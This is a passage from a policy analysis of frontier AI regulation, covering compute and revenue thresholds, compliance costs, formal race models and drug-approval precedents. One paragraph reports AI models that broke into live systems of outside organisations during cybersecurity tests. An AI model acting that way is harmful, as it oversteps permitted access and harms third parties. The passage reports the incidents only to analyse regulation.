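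The transparency laws of California, New York and Illinois, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) examines, use almost the same thresholds. The FRONTIER Act, which could become the first comprehensive federal framework for frontier AI (Restrepo, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, 2026), has two tiers based on money.

| Rule | Training computation | Money |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois (law) | Over 10^26 FLOP | About $500 million in yearly revenue |
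| EU AI Act, strictest tier (law) | 10^25 FLOP | None |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" developer (bill) | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, over three years |
| FRONTIER Act, "very large" developer (bill) | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, over three years |
| Anthropic's framework (proposal) | Over 10^25 FLOP | Over $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly AI research spending |

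Under the FRONTIER Act, a "large" developer would have to publish a safety framework, commission a yearly audit of whether it follows that framework, register with the government and pay a fee. A "very large" developer would also need a licensed organisation to continually assess whether its safety measures are adequate. A developer with a model trained on more than 10^26 FLOP but too little money to count as "large" would still have to publish a report with each new model and report serious incidents.

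A laboratory that has raised billions of dollars but has no revenue would escape the main duties in the three states and under the bill. Anthropic's proposal, which applies to developers that exceed either a revenue or a research spending threshold, would cover that laboratory once it spent more than $1 billion a year on research.

As of May 2026, Epoch AI had counted three models above 10^26 FLOP, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26, according to CSIS. The count is probably too low, since leading companies rarely publish these figures. Anthropic and Google have almost certainly also passed 10^26, and Meta probably has. All five companies have enough money to meet every financial test in the table.

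Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and China's Alibaba easily meet the financial tests, so whether the rules cover them depends on how much computation their largest models used. The FRONTIER Act counts the revenue of affiliated companies, so a laboratory inside a large company can meet the financial test even if it gives its models away. France's Mistral probably exceeds the EU's threshold but may not exceed the American one.

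Some capable open-weight models were trained with too little computation to reach the thresholds. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation, in floating-point operations (FLOP), as six times the number of parameters active at each step times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. DeepSeek-V3, released in late 2024, had 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, comes to about 3 × 10^24. Newer models from both companies are probably larger. Smaller developers such as Cohere and Magic probably remain below 10^26 FLOP.

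Open-weight developers above the threshold would have one advantage under the FRONTIER Act, because its security duty covers only "nonpublic" weights and so would not prevent them from publishing a model. But the bill gives releasing weights as an example of a change that may require a new report on the model's risks.

The rules will cover more models unless governments raise the thresholds. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, cites an Epoch AI projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, and calls the cost that falls on developers of harmless models a "compliance tax". In the United States, the financial tests would still exempt many of these developers. The FRONTIER Act would let the government raise its thresholds but not lower them, whereas the EU's AI Office can extend the rules to a smaller model it considers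 dangerous enough.

### The smallest developers that would have to comply

A developer that barely counts as "large" under the FRONTIER Act spends an average of about $330 million a year on AI and has about $17 million in revenue. If it needed the same specialists, tests and audits as the second-tier company in the cost sheet, and spent the same share of its budget on computing, compliance would cost about $26 million a year, excluding the cost of any delay. That is 8 percent of its spending but more than its revenue. Whether it could pay would depend on its investors, who already cover almost all of its costs.

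Penalties would also weigh more heavily on the smallest "large" developer. The bill allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A single violation that lasted a month could cost $30 million, which is nearly two years of that developer's revenue and about four hours of Anthropic's. Anthropic's proposal would instead make penalties rise with a company's global revenue.

The state laws are more affordable. A company with $500 million in revenue would spend about 2 percent of it on the in-house tests, audits and reporting in the cost sheet, and California and New York do not require the audits.

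The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is the most likely to reach a developer that cannot pay, because it has no minimum revenue. As a rough guide to scale, a bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024 paired 10^25 FLOP with a computing cost of $10 million, according to CSIS. A company that can afford a $10 million training run could therefore face the EU's strictest duties, which are to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity. In the cost sheet, the minimum teams and tests for this work cost about $20 million a year, even without an outside audit, which is a third of the budget of a developer that spends $60 million a year.

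Two features of the EU's rules reduce this burden. A developer can avoid the strictest tier by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Act also lets developers evaluate their own models. A voluntary code of practice calls for outside evaluators, but it exempts models similar to one already considered safe and developers that cannot find suitable experts. A small company could probably comply with fewer specialists than the sheet assumes, although regulators might then doubt the quality of its tests.

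### Do chips, capital and talent already keep these developers out?

Most frontier developers could pay for compliance. The second-tier developer's whole compliance bill, excluding the cost of delay, would run a one-gigawatt data centre for about 31 hours, at Epoch AI's estimate of $23 million a day. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time it filed to go public (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), and it has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, most of it on computing and infrastructure, according to Nolan. Even a $2 billion compliance bill would not stop a company that could raise this much money.

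Newcomers also pay more for the same computing. Anthropic told investors that capacity currently costs significantly more under short-term contracts than under its multi-year deals. A start-up with uncertain prospects will find it hard to sign a multi-year deal, because the supplier needs to believe the start-up will still exist in a few years.

Talent is also a barrier. Only a handful of firms have the technical expertise that the largest models require, according to CSIS. Safety rules would increase demand for scarce specialists. The second-tier developer in the cost sheet needs 36 of them for testing, security and compliance, and the leaders can outbid it. In a single quarter, Anthropic recorded $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations, which is more than the hypothetical leader's entire compliance bill for a year without delay.

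Compliance costs exclude a developer that these barriers have not already excluded only if it has enough money to train and sell a model but not enough to comply as well. Without delay, that gap is small for the second-tier company, which would be excluded only if it could raise $600 million a year but not $630 million. A developer with a $60 million budget would need about $80 million under the EU's rules, a much larger gap relative to its budget. The gap also widens for any start-up that must wait months for approval or meet the security levels designed to stop foreign governments.

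Compliance will probably become a more important barrier as computing costs fall. If a model above 10^26 FLOP eventually costs $10 million to train instead of $100 million, many more companies will be able to build one, but each will still need people to test and guard it. The American thresholds would exempt most of these companies until they had spent a billion dollars over three years and begun to find customers. At that point, they would probably also need to ask their investors for more money.

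## Does a field with fewer developers race less?

If the cost of a safety rule drives out one of five developers, the other four will race less only if competing with the fifth was part of why they cut corners on safety. In the best-known formal models of an AI race, fewer competitors usually means less racing. But these models mostly treat the competitors as equals, whereas a costly rule is likely to remove the weakest.

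### Why more rivals could mean more risk

A developer that spends longer on safety is less likely to finish first. Its own model is also less likely to cause a disaster, but the developer benefits from that only if its model wins. It wins half the time against one equal rival and one time in ten against nine, so careful work is much less likely to benefit it in the larger field.

A larger group is also more likely to include a reckless member. If each developer has an independent 10 percent chance of ignoring safety, a group of two has a 19 percent chance of including at least one that does, and a group of five has a 41 percent chance. The others may then cut corners to keep up. Finally, a catastrophe caused by one developer would hurt them all, so each has a reason to ignore the part of the danger from its own haste that falls on the others.

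### When only the winner's safety counts

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned the first of these ideas into a simple model. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level, s, is the probability that this AI works as intended. If it does, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e, or "enmity", measures how much a team minds losing. If it doesn't, there is a disaster and every team gets 0. When e is 1, a rival's success is therefore as bad for a team as a disaster.

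Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut only adds risk, at a cost of ε/n. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

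Safety therefore falls as the number of teams grows. With μ and e both equal to 1, going from two teams to five lowers the safety level each team chooses from one half to one fifth, which raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 80 percent.

The result weakens when each team knows its own capability but not the others'. Only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. If capability matters little compared with risk-taking, adding teams still raises the chance of disaster. With e at 0.5 and μ at 1, that chance is 56 percent for two teams and 72 percent for five. If capability matters much more, with μ at 5, the chance falls from 3 percent for two teams to 1.3 percent for five.

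When everyone's capability is public, the result depends on the gap between the top two teams. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. The runner-up can overtake by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, which is then also roughly its expected payoff. If it accepts defeat, it expects (1 − e)s. Overtaking isn't worthwhile as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader chooses

s = Δ/e, again up to a maximum of 1.

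The number of teams does not appear in this formula. It matters only because capabilities are random, so the top two are usually closer together when there are more teams. With n teams, the average gap between them is μ/(n + 1). When μ and e are both 1, the chance of disaster is 67 percent for two teams and 83 percent for five.

A safety rule does not remove developers at random, and the risk of disaster depends on which ones leave. Suppose three developers have capabilities of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.30, and an enmity of 1. The leader is 0.05 ahead, so it chooses a safety level of 0.05 and the chance of disaster is 95 percent. If the weakest developer leaves, that chance stays the same. If the runner-up leaves, the lead grows to 0.60 and the chance falls to 40 percent. Adding ten more developers with a capability of 0.30 would then leave it at 40 percent.

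The formula also suggests ways to slow the race without removing any developers. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise by every firm to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes. If the firms pledge half, and all value those causes as much as their own profits, enmity falls by half, so the leader can be twice as safe with the same lead.

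### When one reckless team is enough

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a longer race in which teams tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. A team that ignores safety precautions works faster, 1.5 times as fast in the main example, but risks a setback that wipes out its earnings. If the final prize is far larger than the income along the way, the teams would earn more collectively by taking precautions whenever the risk of a setback is above 33 percent. But with two teams, safe behaviour spreads only if the risk is above 78 percent. Between those two levels of risk, the teams end up ignoring precautions even though they would all earn more if everyone followed them.

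The 33 percent figure is the same for any number of teams. The upper figure rises to 94 percent with five teams, because a larger group is more likely to contain an unsafe team, which then wins. The formula gives 88 percent for three teams and 92 percent for four. Going from five teams to four therefore lowers the upper figure only slightly, while going from three to two lowers it more.

The model is a limited guide to regulation because it measures welfare by the teams' own earnings, leaving out harm to the public, and because its result depends on the prize being large and near. If the prize is so distant that teams care mainly about current income, speed matters much less, and careful teams usually do better unless the risk of a setback is low.

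### How much of the pressure comes from rivals?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the different reasons for racing. Its model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer decides how much of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. Using less delays the end of the period, which gives safety research more time but prolongs exposure to models that are already dangerous. In the main scenario, delay reduces the danger on balance.

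Gan then asks how much safer a month's delay must make the world before a developer will accept it. The measure is the cumulative hazard, a running total of danger that corresponds to a 75 percent chance of catastrophe when it reaches 1.39. Three racing developers accept a month's delay only if it lowers this total by at least 0.083, or 8.3 percent in Gan's units. That hurdle has three parts:

- **Discounting (0.25 percent).** A developer prefers to receive its profits sooner, even without competitors.
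- **Shared hazard (0.50 percent).** Each of the three counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, so a delay must remove three times as much danger to seem worthwhile.
- **The contest (7.5 percent).** A developer that arrives a month earlier has a better chance of winning the market from the others.

For N developers, the hurdle is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds, and π is the winner's prize as a share of the industry's total value. If one rule set the pace for all developers, the hurdle would be only r, because no one would gain an advantage by hurrying.

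The hurdle rises with the number of developers, from 5.0 percent for two to 10.6 percent for four. The results below all start from a race between three equal developers, each spending 5 percent of its computing on safety.

| Change | Share of computing spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% |
| One developer fewer | 11% | 53% |
| One developer more | 95% | 81% |
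| One developer slows to the best common pace | 0.06% for that developer, 35% for the others | 57% |
| A head start is half as decisive | 8% | 49% |
| Every developer must spend 25% on safety | 75% | 54% |
| A common pace that delays the end by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 47% |
| The best common pace, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 6% |

In this model, losing one of three developers has a large effect, and so does halving the advantage of a head start, which drives no developer out. Gan finds that open publication would have an even larger effect in the ideal case, where every developer publishes its findings on capabilities immediately. Nobody could then get ahead, and the whole industry would slow to the best common pace. Real developers publish late and keep some results private, so the actual effect would be smaller.

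These percentages illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75 percent chance of catastrophe from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the strength of the contest so that three developers would spend half their computing on research. The contest therefore has to account for whatever discounting and shared hazard leave unexplained. Its importance also depends on which cause Gan removes first. Removing only the contest lowers the chance of catastrophe to 12 percent, and removing only the shared-hazard problem lowers it to 33 percent. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the difference between racing and the best common pace. That share falls to 44 percent if the initial chance of catastrophe is 25 percent instead of 75.

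The effect of the number of developers is also less certain than it appears in the table. The main version of the model divides a fixed amount of danger among the developers, so each becomes less dangerous when another joins. If each developer instead brings its own danger, the hurdle no longer keeps rising. Gan's formula then gives 7.5 percent for two developers, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five. In the cases Gan calculated, the chance of catastrophe still grows with each added developer, because there are more places where something can go wrong.

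The number of developers also affects whether caution spreads. When one developer slows down slightly, the others follow only if the prize is large enough compared with what a surviving developer is worth without it. With two developers, any prize is large enough. With three, the prize must be more than three times that value, and with four, more than eight times. A careful company would therefore influence a single rival more easily than several.

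### Fewer firms, or firms with less money?

A compliance cost can reduce the number of firms, but it also takes money from those that remain. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies both effects in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. If more firms share the same total resources, the industry devotes a larger share to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe.

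In the model, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI only when there are fewer than a critical number of them. When there are more, they keep racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe caused by a rival would hurt a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

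Extra resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety reverses at the same critical number. Extra money can make AGI safer when there are few firms, because developers can afford both speed and safety, but it makes AGI more dangerous when there are many. A rule could therefore lose some of its benefit by making the surviving firms poorer, at least if they had to spend the money on paperwork instead of useful tests. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors while supporting those that remain.

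Even a field with only two firms can race. Gan summarises another 2026 model, by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance towards a safety limit that rises over time. A disaster would hurt both firms. They can race indefinitely if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Firms also find it harder to keep to a slower pace if they can hide their capabilities.

That last result seems to conflict with Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information about capabilities generally makes a race more dangerous. The results probably differ because the firms can use the information differently. In a single race without agreements, a team that knows a rival is close has a reason to take more risks. But when each firm slows down only as long as its rival does, it needs to know whether the rival has actually slowed down.

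### Why two close rivals may race harder than many

Economists studied similar races for patents long before they studied AI, and they disagreed about whether more rivals make each firm try harder. In a 1979 model by Glenn Loury, firms pay for their research in advance, and each spends less when more rivals enter because it is less likely to win. The invention still arrives sooner because more firms are looking for it. A year later, Tom Lee and Louis Wilde changed one assumption, letting firms pay for research as they went along, and found that each firm spent more when rivals entered.

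In later models, firms could see who was ahead. Drew Fudenberg, Richard Gilbert, Joseph Stiglitz and Jean Tirole showed in 1983 that a follower with no way to jump ahead can give up even when the lead is small, which lets the leader relax. But if one discovery could put the follower in front, both firms keep racing. Christopher Harris and John Vickers found in 1987 that firms try harder as the gap between them narrows, and that the leader tries harder than the follower.

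AI looks more like a race in which followers can jump ahead, given how quickly other laboratories overtook GPT-4. The leader in such a race cannot safely ignore a company slightly behind it, even if that company is its only rival.

The closeness of rivals also matters in ordinary industries. In a 2005 paper, Philippe Aghion and colleagues compared British companies' patents with the strength of competition in their industries. They found that innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell. They suggested that firms level with each other innovate to escape competition, while a firm far behind may decide that catching up would earn too little to be worth the effort. The rise and fall were steeper in industries where firms were closely matched.

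This evidence applies to AI safety only indirectly. Aghion and colleagues measured competition by profit margins rather than the number of firms, and more patents do not imply less safety. But if developers get ahead partly by shortening tests, the desire to escape a close rival would also encourage them to take risks. Removing companies that had already fallen far behind would do little to reduce that desire.

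Governments may face the same problem even when only two compete. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan asks why the United States and China are both speeding up their investment in AI while acknowledging that it could cause a global catastrophe. Standard investment theory predicts that great uncertainty will make investors wait. Tan models the situation as a game of preemption, in which each side tries to act before the other.

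### What players did when they fell behind

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested some of these ideas on people recruited online. The main analysis covers 338 participants in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company in a technology race and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved the company forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved it one and a half. The unsafe choice also paid more immediately, whatever the rival did. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, and the player ahead at the end won a prize worth £2.

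Unsafe choices created a risk that the winner would lose everything earned in the race. The risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, for a player who had always chosen the unsafe option, and half that for a player who had chosen it half the time.

| Maximum risk of losing everything | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| 10% | 64% |
| 60% | 56% |
| 90% | 56% |

Players hardly responded to the increase from 60 to 90 percent, the comparison the researchers had planned in advance. This is surprising because, of the simple strategies the researchers analysed, starting safely and then copying the rival should have become the best at 90 percent. Players' general willingness to gamble did not predict their choices either. The 10 percent group took more risks, but the researchers added it later and it had a different mix of nationalities, so the higher stakes may not explain the whole difference.

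The rival's last move was the strongest predictor of a player's choice. The odds that a player would choose the unsafe option were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. Among pairs in which both had just played safe, players who were further behind also seemed more likely to switch to unsafe development, but the evidence is fairly weak because the effect was statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not in another. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, those ahead were, if anything, more likely to make another. The title's claim about falling behind therefore holds, at best, for players who had just played safe.

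The researchers looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had found nothing, so another experiment would need to confirm them. Because every race had exactly two players, the results also cannot show whether a third would have made the others less careful. They do suggest that a developer's behaviour depends on which rivals remain. A rule that drove out a careful company and left a reckless one could make the survivors race harder. Compliance costs could do this because they drive out companies that can't pay, however careful those companies are.

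### When competition makes products safer

Competition can also improve safety if customers punish companies for unsafe products. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a single AI developer that sells access to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. If a chatbot insults a customer or gives bad legal advice, the agency that uses it loses money. Both the developer and the agencies can pay for extra training to make such accidents rarer.

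The agencies generally spend more on reducing accident costs than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals, but a customer who moves from one agency to another adds little to the industry's profit. With five agencies and moderately similar services, Tsoy's formulas imply that an agency gains 2.3 times as much from reducing its accident costs as the whole industry does.

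But more competition does not increase every kind of safety spending. As the number of agencies grows, each sells less and spends less on its own training. The AI developer tends to spend more, because one improvement benefits all its customers. It may still spend too little, since it receives only part of the value it creates.

Tsoy's result is compatible with the racing models because it concerns different harms and different competitors. Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risks and has only one AI developer, so the competition is between that developer's customers. A travel agency can notice bad advice and pay for a better chatbot, but it has much less reason to pay for protection against a disaster that would affect everyone, whichever developer it bought from.

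### The count or the gap?

The answer depends partly on which developers could cause a catastrophe. If only the first developer to build a very powerful AI can cause one, as Armstrong and colleagues assume, the main concern is how close the runner-up is. If any developer can cause one, as in Gan's model, each additional developer is another possible source of disaster, even if it has no chance of winning. Removing a trailing developer could then reduce the total danger even if the leaders became no more careful.

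The gap between the leaders probably affects racing more than the number of firms does. The strongest results on the number of firms come from models of equal competitors, in which every firm that leaves is a serious rival. Once some firms are clearly ahead, a distant follower has little effect on them. The number still matters when it is very small. Going from three close rivals to two could make restraint easier, and going from two to one would end the race between them.

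A wide gap isn't always safe either. In the patent models, a follower with little hope of catching up stops trying, but it might gamble instead, as some players in the experiment may have done. Gambling would be especially dangerous if a trailing company could cause a catastrophe with a model much less capable than the best one.

Compliance costs are most likely to drive out second-tier developers. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI would then race each other about as hard as before, unless one of the developers that left had been about to catch up. Driving out one of those three could have a larger effect, but compliance would probably take too small a share of their spending to make that likely.

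## How much of a rule's safety benefit would come from developers leaving?

Driving out a second-tier developer may do little to ease competition among the leaders, but it still removes a company that might have caused a disaster. The calculation below compares the gain from removing it with the gain from safer conduct. Its numbers are all assumptions, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

### A strict rule and a weak rule

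Suppose there are five developers, and each has an independent 4 percent chance of a serious failure in any year. The chance of at least one failure in a year is then 1 − 0.96⁵, or 18.5 percent. A strict rule lowers each developer's chance to 2 percent, while a weak rule lowers it only to 3.8 percent. Complying with either rule costs enough to drive out one developer.

| Chance of at least one failure in a year | Five developers | Four developers |
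|---|---|---|
| No rule (4% each) | 18.5% | 15.1% |
| Weak rule (3.8% each) | 17.6% | 14.4% |
| Strict rule (2% each) | 9.6% | 7.8% |

The strict rule lowers the chance of a failure by 10.7 percentage points, from 18.5 to 7.8 percent. How much of this comes from a developer leaving depends on whether its exit is counted before or after the improvement in conduct. If conduct improves first, the developer has only a 2 percent chance of failure when it leaves, and its exit lowers the overall chance by 1.8 points. If it leaves first, it has a 4 percent chance, and its exit lowers the overall chance by 3.4 points. Neither order is more correct, because the same rule causes both changes. A reasonable compromise is to average the two results, as Gan does when separating the causes of racing.

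| Percentage points gained | Conduct counted first | Exit counted first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule: conduct | 8.9 | 7.3 | 8.1 |
| Strict rule: exit | 1.8 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Weak rule: conduct | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Weak rule: exit | 3.3 | 3.4 | 3.3 |

About three quarters of the strict rule's benefit comes from developers behaving more safely, while about four fifths of the weak rule's benefit comes from developers leaving. The two effects are equal when the rule makes each developer about a fifth safer, because losing one of the five developers also removes a fifth of the danger. If two of the five left, the rule would have to make each developer two fifths safer for the effects to be equal. So when a rule is burdensome but changes behaviour little, most of its benefit comes from developers leaving. An example would be a rule that makes developers wait a long time for approval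 from a regulator that tests very little.

Nobody knows how much safer a real rule would make each developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found limited evidence on the long-term effectiveness of the safety measures that several leading developers have adopted voluntarily. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, respondents expected all 24 risks to become less severe if companies and governments took cost-effective measures against them, but even then gave each risk more than a 5 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome. These judgements suggest that such measures would help, but they are too general to show whether a particular rule would be closer to the strict case or the weak one.

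### Which developer leaves?

The calculation treats all developers as equally dangerous. Suppose instead that four are careful, with a 2 percent chance of failure each, and one is reckless, with a 12 percent chance. The chance that at least one fails is 18.8 percent, about the same as before. It falls by 11.1 percentage points if the reckless developer leaves, but by only 1.7 if a careful one does.

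A compliance cost drives out developers that cannot pay it, who may or may not be the reckless ones. Inability to pay is somewhat connected to recklessness, because a developer that has done little testing must spend more to comply. A poor company also has less to lose from a disaster, since it could not pay for the damage. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) found little evidence of this problem among major AI developers, but it could be more serious among second-tier ones. However, a second-tier developer's models may be too weak to do much harm. If its chance of failure were 1 percent and the others' 4 percent, its exit would lower the overall chance of a failure by less than one percentage point.

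The best-known incidents of 2026 happened at companies that no plausible compliance cost would drive out. Moyo's *Claude AI breaches three firms during tests* (2026) reported that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found that three of its models had broken into the live systems of three organisations. Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) described a similar case at Meta. A small company that never ran such tests, or never reviewed them, would have had nothing to report, so these incidents do not show that large developers are more reckless.

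Even when the reckless developer is the one that can't afford to comply, its leaving would reduce risk only a little more than its complying would. If it stayed and the rule brought its chance of failure down to 2 percent, the total would fall by 9.2 points, compared with 11.1 if it left. A government that paid for the developer to comply would therefore keep more than four fifths of the benefit of its leaving.

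### What happens to the survivors?

When a developer closes, its researchers look for new jobs, its computing capacity goes to someone else and its customers choose another model. If the danger depends on how much AI work the industry does, much of that danger may move to the surviving companies. Suppose the fifth developer's 4 percent spreads evenly over the other four, so that each now has a 5 percent chance of failure. The total is again 18.5 percent, so the exit has not reduced the risk. The transfer might still help if the survivors used the resources more carefully. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues would expect them to, because in their model an industry with fixed resources spends more of them on safety when it has fewer firms.

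The remaining developers may also take more care because they have one fewer rival, and this extra care counts as part of the entry effect. To match the strict rule's conduct effect, losing a rival would have to make each of the four remaining developers about 37 percent safer. That is possible if the rival was strong, as in Gan's race between three equal developers, but losing a distant follower would presumably change much less.

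The remaining developers could instead respond to the rule by speeding up. Gan considers a 25 percent rise in the productivity of safety research, which would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if developers kept the same pace. But waiting then removes less danger, so developers raise the share of their computing that they spend on capability research from 50 to 61 percent, and the chance falls only to 66 percent. Across the improvements that Gan tested, this speedup cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the gain. If developers under the strict rule lost 30 percent of their improvement in this way, each one's chance of failure would be 2.6 percent instead of 2 percent. Conduct would still contribute more than exit, at 5.6 points compared with 2.9.

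### When failures share a cause

Developers that use the same methods or suppliers can fail for the same reason. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) notes that the incidents at the three companies reportedly involved one outside firm. Moyo identifies Anthropic's testing partner as Irregular and reports that a configuration mistake had left the models with internet access.

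Suppose that half of each developer's 4 percent risk of failure comes from its own mistakes, and half from a shared flaw that would affect every developer at once. The chance of at least one failure is then 11.4 percent. Losing a developer lowers it by 1.8 percentage points, compared with 3.4 when failures are independent, because the shared flaw remains. Halving both kinds of risk lowers it by 5.6 points. If every failure had a shared cause, the total chance would be 4 percent for any number of developers, so a developer's exit would not change it.

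A safety rule might itself create a shared cause of failure. If it required outside tests that only a few firms could perform, a mistake by one of those firms could affect the whole industry.

### How a weak floor can lower safety when nobody leaves

So far, the rule has always made developers at least slightly safer, but *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes a case in which it makes a product less safe. A general developer builds a model, and a specialist then adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. Each can add safety, at a cost equal to the square of the amount it adds. Customers pay more for a safer product, and revenue equals the product's final safety level. In the simplest version, the two companies share the revenue equally.

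1. Without a rule, each company adds safety until a little more would cost more than its half of the extra revenue. Both stop at 0.25, so the product's safety is 0.50. Each company receives 0.25, spends 0.0625 and makes a profit of 0.1875.
2. The regulator now requires the specialist to deliver a product with a safety level of at least 0.49. This seems harmless, because the product already exceeds it.
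3. The general developer stops adding safety. The specialist must now supply the whole 0.49, which costs it 0.240 out of revenue of 0.245. It still makes a tiny profit, so it stays.
4. The general developer receives 0.245 and spends nothing, which is better than its earlier profit of 0.1875. The product's safety has fallen from 0.50 to 0.49.

The general developer could do this only because the rule guarantees that someone else will make up the difference. Without the rule, the specialist would have added only its usual 0.25, and the general developer's half of the revenue would have been 0.125.

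A weaker rule can reduce safety more. With equal shares, the formulas imply that any floor between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety to the level of the floor, so the lowest floor in that range reduces it by a quarter. Below 0.375, the general developer earns more by continuing to invest, and the rule changes nothing. Laufer and colleagues also let the companies bargain over their shares after the regulator announces the floor of 0.49. The general developer then takes 88 percent of the revenue and adds some safety itself, but the product still ends up at 0.49. They prove that for any fixed division of revenue that gives both companies a share, some floor will lower safety.

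The problem disappears if the regulator also sets a suitable floor for the general developer. With floors of 0.5 for the general developer and 1 for the finished product, safety doubles and each company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. Both companies would have liked to invest more from the start, but neither could rely on the other to do so.

Tsoy finds no backfiring in a similar model, probably because the specialists behave differently. In Laufer and colleagues' model, a specialist without a rule adds the same amount of safety however safe the original AI model is. In Tsoy's, a specialist that invests in safety at all makes up any shortfall from the level it wants, so a required minimum below that level gives the general developer no new opportunity to save money. Which description is more accurate is an empirical question. Either way, the danger of backfiring comes from rules that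 bind only the specialist, whereas the main American laws and bills on frontier AI bind the company that trains the model.

If a rule drives some developers out, it could appear to work even though it makes every remaining developer more dangerous. Suppose a rule raises each developer's chance of failure from 4 to 4.2 percent and drives one of the five out. The chance that at least one developer fails still falls, from 18.5 to 15.8 percent. The specialist in the example is also close to leaving, since the rule has taken 97 percent of its profit.

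### What would one have to measure?

Counting serious failures would not separate the two effects. The five developers in the illustration would have about two in ten years without a rule, and about one with the strict rule if none of them left. Chance alone could easily produce that difference. Minor incidents are more common, but a rule that requires companies to report them will raise the recorded number even if the true number falls.

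A better way to measure conduct would be for one outside body to run the same tests on each developer's models before and after the rule took effect. Researchers would also need to know how long each company tested a model before release, how many problems it fixed and how much computing it used for safety work. Spending figures alone could mislead, because a company may count work on reliability as either safety or product improvement.

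A rule's direct influence on conduct can be estimated by comparing developers just above its coverage threshold, who must follow it, with those just below, who need not. Both groups face the same rivals, so if the first improves more, the difference probably reflects that direct influence. The comparison would be weak with only a few developers near the threshold, and misleading if careless ones deliberately stayed below it.

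To measure the entry effect, researchers could study developers that left for reasons unrelated to regulation, such as a failed product or a dispute among the founders. If the remaining companies then tested for longer, the loss of a rival probably made them more careful. The effect would depend on whether the departed company had been close behind them and how many of its staff, chips and customers they took over.

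Finally, researchers would need a record of which developers left or stayed out because of the rule, including those that a count of bankruptcies would miss. For companies that were never founded, the best available evidence might be investors' records of which proposals they rejected and why. Researchers would have to start collecting most of this information before the rule took effect, because a developer that has closed can't show how carefully it tested its models.

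## What did approval requirements do to drug and device makers?

In 1962 the US Congress made an existing approval requirement for drugs much stricter. Economists had records of new drugs from before the change, so they could compare the periods before and after it, which is not yet possible for AI rules. They have argued ever since about how many drugs the law prevented and which companies stopped developing them.

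### From proof of safety to proof of efficacy

In 1937, a liquid medicine containing a poison used as antifreeze killed more than 100 people, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to license AI models. A 1938 law then required companies to get approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) by showing that a new drug was safe, but they could sell it if the agency did not object in time. After thalidomide caused thousands of birth defects, mostly outside the United States, amendments in 1962 required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. The amendments also gave the FDA power over tests on people and ended automatic approval.

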